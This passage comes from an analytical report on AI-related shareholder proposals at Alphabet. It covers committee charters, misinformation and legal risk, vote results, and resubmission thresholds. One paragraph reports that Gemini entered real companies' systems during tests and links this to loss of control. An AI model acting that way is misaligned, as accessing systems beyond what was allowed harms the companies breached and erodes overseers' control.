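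The board then cited this wording as evidence of good oversight. When SHARE asked for a human rights assessment in 2023 and 2024, the board replied that oversight of human rights was "specifically codified" in the committee's charter. Yet in the same 2024 proxy statement, it told Trillium that mentioning AI in the charter would bring no added benefit because the broader categories already covered it.

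In October 2025 the board divided the committee's work. Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter makes the new committee responsible for the main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, along with compliance. The *Audit Committee* charter now begins with accounting, auditors and financial matters such as tax planning. SHARE (2026) says the board removed oversight of civil and human rights from the charter in the process. The board did not dispute this in its reply, but defended the use of broad categories and said the new committee would help oversee AI risks "as needed".

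The new committee resulted from an antitrust lawsuit in which shareholders claimed that the directors had breached their duties by allowing "systematic anticompetitive behavior" in search, advertising and the Google Play app store. SHARE reports that in the 2025 settlement Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on the claims and to revise its compliance structure, partly by splitting regulatory oversight between the two committees.

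The chair's letter in the 2026 proxy statement doesn't mention the lawsuit. It presents the committee as part of the board's commitment to "robust oversight" and links the new charters to emerging technology and generative AI. Elsewhere in the document, the board says that shareholder feedback informed its governance improvements, including the committee.

The proponents of the 2023 review had suggested moving some risks to a separate committee. The board replied that past evaluations had found no significant problem with the scope of the Audit Committee's duties. It made the change two years later, after the shareholders sued. The change is poor evidence that AI proposals influence Alphabet, because the lawsuit is a more likely cause.

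SHARE argues that the board has now scattered responsibility for AI across three committees. The split matters less than it seems, because the same three directors (Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington) sit on both the Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee, and Ferguson chairs both. Washington also chairs the Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee, which the board credits with overseeing AI talent. An AI problem would probably reach the same people whichever committee heard about it first. But the shared membership of the Audit and Risk committees also weakens the chair's claim that the new committee provides "specialized focus".

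Other companies assign oversight of AI to board committees in writing. According to SHARE, Microsoft assigns responsible AI to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, and Meta assigns generative AI to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee. Accenture lists artificial intelligence among the risks that its audit committee must discuss. Alphabet could add AI in a few words and keep all its broad categories.

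SHARE also cites Glass Lewis research, which found that 63% of S&P 100 companies had assigned AI oversight to a particular committee. Almost half of the US investors in its 2026 survey wanted that duty written into a charter or similar document.

Neither side has shown that the charter's wording changes what directors do. SHARE offers no evidence that companies with AI in a charter have fewer AI failures. The board argued in 2024 that leaving a subject out of the charter does not indicate how much time the committee spends on it. If so, adding AI would do no harm. The complaint about wasted resources hardly applies, because SHARE wants an amended charter, not a report. SHARE has the better argument on this point, though its request is modest.

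### How much the risks could cost Alphabet

A risk is material if a reasonable investor would think it important when deciding how to vote or whether to buy the stock. The proponents have many examples of Google's AI going wrong, but much less evidence of what those failures cost.

In its proposal, Vancity states that Gemini "spreads false claims" nearly 17% of the time. The figure comes from a NewsGuard audit that tests each chatbot on ten false claims circulating in the news. Each claim is put to the chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. That makes 30 prompts, so 17% means that Gemini failed on five. One more failure would have raised the figure to 20%. Vancity does not mention that the chatbots in the audit failed 35% of the time on average, about twice Gemini's rate.

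The audit shows that Gemini can repeat a known falsehood, sometimes when the user pushes for it, but it does not measure how often Gemini is wrong when people ask about recipes or tax forms. Open MIC's *Google's AI Misinformation Risk* applies the audit's figure to AI Overviews, a different product whose true error rate could be higher or lower.

Vancity also cites a NewsGuard test in which Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, advanced false claims every time it was prompted to. The test measures how often the generator helps someone who wants to deceive, so it is weak evidence about accidental errors. It is still a bad result for a company whose policies are supposed to stop harmful falsehoods, and the board did not address it directly.

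A June 2026 ruling by a regional court in Munich is more useful evidence about legal risk. The court issued a temporary injunction barring Google from spreading false claims about two local publishers through AI Overviews. Open MIC says the overviews had tied the publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies, and had made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements, unlike ordinary search results, which point to other people's pages. If higher courts agree, Google could be responsible for false statements in its overviews. Google said it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final.

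Google also said that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate, which can be true even if many contain errors. If each of the product's two billion monthly users saw only one overview a month, and 1% of those contained a false statement, Google would be publishing 20 million false answers a month. Few would defame anyone, but a court could find Google liable for a single one that did.

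A conservative activist has also sued Google in Delaware over false statements by its AI, and a company has sued it in Minnesota over AI Overviews. A Brazilian court ordered Google to pay damages for AI-generated misinformation. Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company whose technology Google licensed, settled lawsuits alleging that chatbots harmed minors, including one over a Florida teenager's suicide. SHARE gives amounts for several other settlements but not for this one.

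| Matter | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine, 2025 | €2.95 billion | Competition in advertising technology |
| Texas settlement, 2025 | $1.375 billion | Data privacy |
| Shareholder settlement, 2025 | $500 million over ten years | Competition |
| Shareholder settlement, 2024 | $350 million | Security flaw in Google+ |
| French fine, 2024 | €250 million | Copyrighted content used to train Bard |
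| Google Assistant settlement, 2026 | $68 million | Recording of private conversations |

Only the last two directly concern AI products, and together they come to about $339 million. AI failures have so far cost Alphabet very little compared with what it spends and earns. The two cases cost less than a day and a half of its 2025 capital expenditure, which was $91.4 billion. The company reported record quarterly revenue in October 2025, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited AI with "driving real business results".

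The larger sums in the table do support the proponents in one way, because they show that Alphabet can profit from a practice for years before regulators and courts make it pay. The same could happen with AI. Alphabet warns in its annual report that unintended consequences of its AI could lead to lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny and harm its results. But companies list almost every conceivable danger in these warnings, so this one shows that such harm is possible, but not that the risk is large.

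In September 2026, after that year's vote, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests. *The Indian Express* put the number of companies at three. The board had cited testing as one of its main safeguards, but in this case the testing led to the intrusions. No proposal had raised loss of control, but an investor who wants to do so in 2027 could cite this incident.

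## How shareholders voted, and what the votes can show

No AI proposal at Alphabet has won a fifth of the vote. SHARE's 2024 request for a human rights impact assessment of targeted advertising came closest, with 18.6%. The vote counts below come from Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), *Form 8-K* (2024) and *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). For 2025, this section gives only percentages. Support percentages exclude abstentions.

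| Year | Proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Targeted advertising | 2,281 | 10,381 | 18.0% |
| 2023 | Algorithms | 2,178 | 10,618 | 17.0% |
| 2023 | Review of the Audit and Compliance Committee | 1,070 | 11,723 | 8.4% |
| 2024 | Targeted advertising | 2,342 | 10,276 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Misinformation | 2,223 | 10,396 | 17.6% |
| 2024 | Board oversight | 935 | 11,693 | 7.4% |
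| 2025 | Targeted advertising | – | – | 14.3% |
| 2025 | Training data | – | – | 12.4% |
| 2025 | Political and religious bias | – | – | 0.5% |
| 2026 | Training data | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.3% |
| 2026 | Misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% |
| 2026 | Energy and climate goals | 907 | 11,427 | 7.4% |
| 2026 | Board oversight | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% |
| 2026 | Water | 185 | 12,131 | 1.5% |

Support for the misinformation and board oversight proposals roughly halved between 2024 and 2026. Support for the targeted advertising proposal fell by almost a quarter in a single year, while support for the training data proposal held steady.

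### Support outside Class B

The founders' Class B shares carry ten votes each and outweigh all other shares in these percentages. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so we can only estimate how outside shareholders voted. The usual method assumes that Class B holders cast all their votes against the proposal.

In 2026, shareholders cast 12,325.6 million votes for or against the misinformation proposal, including 1,145.8 million for. Class B shares carried 8,357.8 million votes. Subtracting those leaves 3,967.8 million, and the votes in favor equal 28.9% of the remainder. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the results, puts the figure at 28.6% because it also counts abstentions.

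The same calculation for 2024 gives 56.3%. Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024) lists 866,994,411 Class B shares, which carry 8,669.9 million votes. That leaves 3,948.3 million other votes, compared with 2,222.5 million votes for the report. For 2025, Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2025) gives 856 million Class B shares. The 2025 estimates below also assume that the total vote was between the 2024 and 2026 levels.

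| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising | 59% | 44–47% | no vote |
| Misinformation | 56% | no vote | 29% |
| Training data | no vote | 38–41% | 38% |
| Board oversight | 24% | no vote | 12% |
| Energy and climate goals | – | – | 23% |
| Political and religious bias | no vote | 2% | no vote |
| Water | no vote | no vote | 5% |

These figures are upper limits on support among Class A shareholders. If some Class B holders didn't vote, the method mistakenly subtracts votes that Class A holders cast against the proposal. If some Class B holders voted for the proposal, it counts their votes as Class A support. Both errors overstate Class A support, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* is wrong to call the method conservative.

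A different vote in 2024 suggests that the errors are real. Shareholders cast 8,676.0 million votes against a proposal to give every share one vote. Class B shares carried 8,669.9 million votes. If all of those were cast against the proposal, only about 6 million of nearly 4 billion Class A votes opposed it, which is hard to believe even for a popular proposal.

Open MIC, which co-filed the 2024 misinformation proposal, published a lower estimate. Its *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) reports that the proposal won 45.7% of the "independent shareholder vote", which leaves out the super-voting shares of the founders and a small group of insiders. That figure requires removing about 7.8 billion votes, or nine-tenths of Class B, and counting the remaining Class B holders as outsiders.

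Alphabet's directors and executive officers held 54.3% of the voting power in 2026, or about 7.7 billion votes. Excluding those votes, instead of all Class B votes, puts support for the 2026 misinformation proposal at about 25%, down from 45.7%. Both methods show a similar fall. Close to half of outside shareholders, though not clearly a majority, wanted the report in 2024, and between a quarter and 30% did in 2026.

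Meta's shareholders voted on a nearly identical proposal in 2024. Open MIC puts independent support there at 56.3%, which matches the Class A estimate for Alphabet only by coincidence. The comparable figure for Alphabet is 45.7%. The gap between the companies was much smaller on proposals for one vote per share, which won 84% of the independent vote at Meta and 81% at Alphabet. Since the same filers made the same request at both companies, the larger gap on AI probably reflects what investors thought of Meta.

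### Why support fell

The votes on targeted advertising allow the cleanest comparison. SHARE and its partners asked for much the same assessment in 2024 and 2025, and the proxy adviser Glass Lewis recommended voting for it both times (*Proxy Paper*, 2025). Between the two votes, Google dropped its pledge not to pursue certain harmful uses of AI, which should have helped a proposal about human rights, but support fell from 18.6% to 14.3%. Neither the proposal's wording nor Glass Lewis' recommendation can explain much of the drop.

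Glass Lewis's advice doesn't seem to have decided the results in 2024 either. Glass Lewis backed all three AI proposals that year, but the one on board oversight got 7.4% of the vote while the other two each got more than 17%. It opposed a proposal on children's online safety that got 14.2% and supported one on reproductive health misinformation that got 6.4%. Other factors must explain these differences, such as the advice of ISS, the other large adviser, or the fund managers' own voting policies.

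A few fund managers could account for most of the change. The misinformation proposal received 1,077 million fewer votes in 2026 than in 2024. BlackRock had 2.5% of Alphabet's voting power in 2026, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. That is about 355 million votes, so three holders of BlackRock's size could have produced nearly the whole drop by switching sides. Alphabet's count does not identify who switched, but the drop need not mean that thousands of investors separately lost interest in AI.

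Support also fell for proposals on subjects other than AI. Excluding the proposals for equal voting rights, four shareholder proposals at Alphabet won more than 15% in 2023, three in 2024 and none in 2026. Support for a report on lobbying fell from 17.9% in 2023 to 15.4% in 2024. Support for more disclosure on climate goals fell from 8.2% in 2025 to 7.3% in 2026, counting abstentions, even though Trillium tied the 2026 version to the electricity demand of AI data centres.

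By contrast, support for the equal voting rights proposal barely changed: it won 30.8% in 2023, 31.3% in 2024 and 31.2% in 2026. Outside shareholders were evidently still willing to vote against the board in large numbers on their own voting power, but they had become less willing to do so on social and environmental questions, which include most of the AI proposals.

Changes in the requests may also have affected support, though not always in the expected direction. SHARE's 2026 proposal on board oversight got half the support of Trillium's 2024 proposal, even though it asked for less and came after Alphabet removed civil and human rights from its committee charters, perhaps because some investors thought the new Risk and Compliance Committee was enough.

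Vancity's switch to a third-party assessment could have reduced support for the misinformation proposal, because an investor might welcome more disclosure but be unwilling to make the company pay outsiders to produce it. However, support for the targeted advertising proposal also fell, without any such change, so a wider shift among large investors is the better explanation for most of the decline.

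### Why the training-data proposal did best in 2026

NLPC, a conservative group, won more votes in 2026 than any other filer of an AI proposal, but little of its support came from conservatives. It received 1,511 million votes, while two other proposals from conservative organisations that year, on viewpoint diversity and politicised content moderation, received 19 million and 26 million. Nearly all of NLPC's votes must have come from investors who did not vote for those two proposals.

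The form of NLPC's request probably helped. NLPC asked for the same kind of report as Arjuna, whose 2024 proposal had won 17.6%. It also made the same request in 2025, when it won 12.37%, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Investors who had already supported the request did not have to consider new wording.

Glass Lewis explained in 2025 why it supported NLPC's proposal. It found that Alphabet disclosed about as much about its use of outside data as Amazon and Meta did. But it thought the issue was moving fast and that more disclosure could help shareholders judge the risk. It pointed to Apple's $95 million settlement over its voice assistant Siri and to a similar lawsuit against Google.

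Glass Lewis was much harder on Inspire's proposal about political and religious bias. It said Inspire had not shown convincingly that the board had failed in its oversight, or that Alphabet had neglected the ethics of AI badly enough to justify the expense. Shareholders also rejected the proposal, giving it 0.5% of the vote. Inspire and NLPC are both conservative, so the filer's politics can't explain the difference. NLPC could point to lawsuits and regulators, and its request made sense to an investor with no opinion on abortion or COVID-19.

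Privacy alone didn't win many votes. Zevin Asset Management's 2026 proposal on how Alphabet handles the data of its users and cloud customers got 6.0%, about half of what NLPC's proposal got.

### How strongly supporters felt

Voting for a report has few consequences for an investor, and voting against a director is a stronger protest. The obvious director to oppose was Roger Ferguson, who is most responsible for overseeing risk as chair of both the Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee. Shareholders cast only 172 million votes against him in 2026, so at least 1.3 billion of the 1.5 billion votes for the training-data report came from shareholders who did not vote against him.

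Shareholders also use director elections to protest about other things. John Hennessy, who chairs the board, received 1,833 million votes against him at the same meeting. Glass Lewis had opposed him the year before over the unequal share classes and the board's diversity, and did not list AI among its concerns. Most of the investors who supported AI reports seem to have wanted more information while still trusting the company's leaders.

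### Which proposals can return in 2027

Low support can keep a subject off later ballots. Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a proposal if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject in the previous five calendar years, the latest vote was in the previous three, and support in that vote was below a threshold. The threshold is 5% after one vote, 15% after two, and 25% after three or more. These thresholds remain in force while the SEC considers abolishing the rule.

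| Subject | Votes since 2023 | Latest support | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising | 3 | 14.3% | 25% |
| Training data | 2 | 12.3% | 15% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 9.3% | 15% |
| Energy and climate goals | 2 | 7.4% | 15% |
| Board oversight | 2, or 3 with the 2023 committee review | 3.7% | 15% or 25% |
| Water | 1 | 1.5% | 5% |
| Political and religious bias | 1 | 0.5% | 5% |

Every subject in the table fell short of the support required for resubmission, so Alphabet could exclude a repeat of any of them in 2027, including the training-data proposal that did best in 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says that the training-data proposal can return, but it gives the thresholds as 5% after one year and 15% after three. The rule sets the threshold by the number of previous votes, and NLPC's proposal has had two, so the 15% threshold applies.

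The threshold applies only if the latest vote on a subject was in the previous three calendar years. Proposals on targeted advertising would therefore be free of it in 2029, and proposals on the subjects of the 2026 votes in 2030. Trillium's 2023 request for more disclosure about algorithms could come back in 2027, because its last vote is now too old to count.

The founders' shares make these thresholds much harder to meet. In 2026, votes outside Class B made up about 32% of the votes for and against the misinformation proposal. At that share, a proposal that all of Class B opposes needs about 47% of the other votes to reach 15% overall, and about 78% to reach 25%. At a company where every share had one vote, the estimated 38% support for the training data proposal and 29% for the misinformation proposal would have exceeded even the highest threshold.

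Alphabet doesn't have to use this power, and it has rarely tried to exclude proposals recently. It printed the 2026 proposal on board oversight even though it could have argued that two earlier votes, both under 15%, covered the same subject. Proponents can also submit a proposal on a different subject, but it has to differ in substance and not only in its title.

A proposal on loss of control would be new, so no threshold should apply unless Alphabet treated it as another version of the board oversight proposal. It would then need 5% of the vote to be safe from exclusion on this ground the following year. With the founders opposed, reaching 5% would take about 16% of the votes outside Class B. That is more than the board oversight proposal received in 2026 but much less than the misinformation proposal did.
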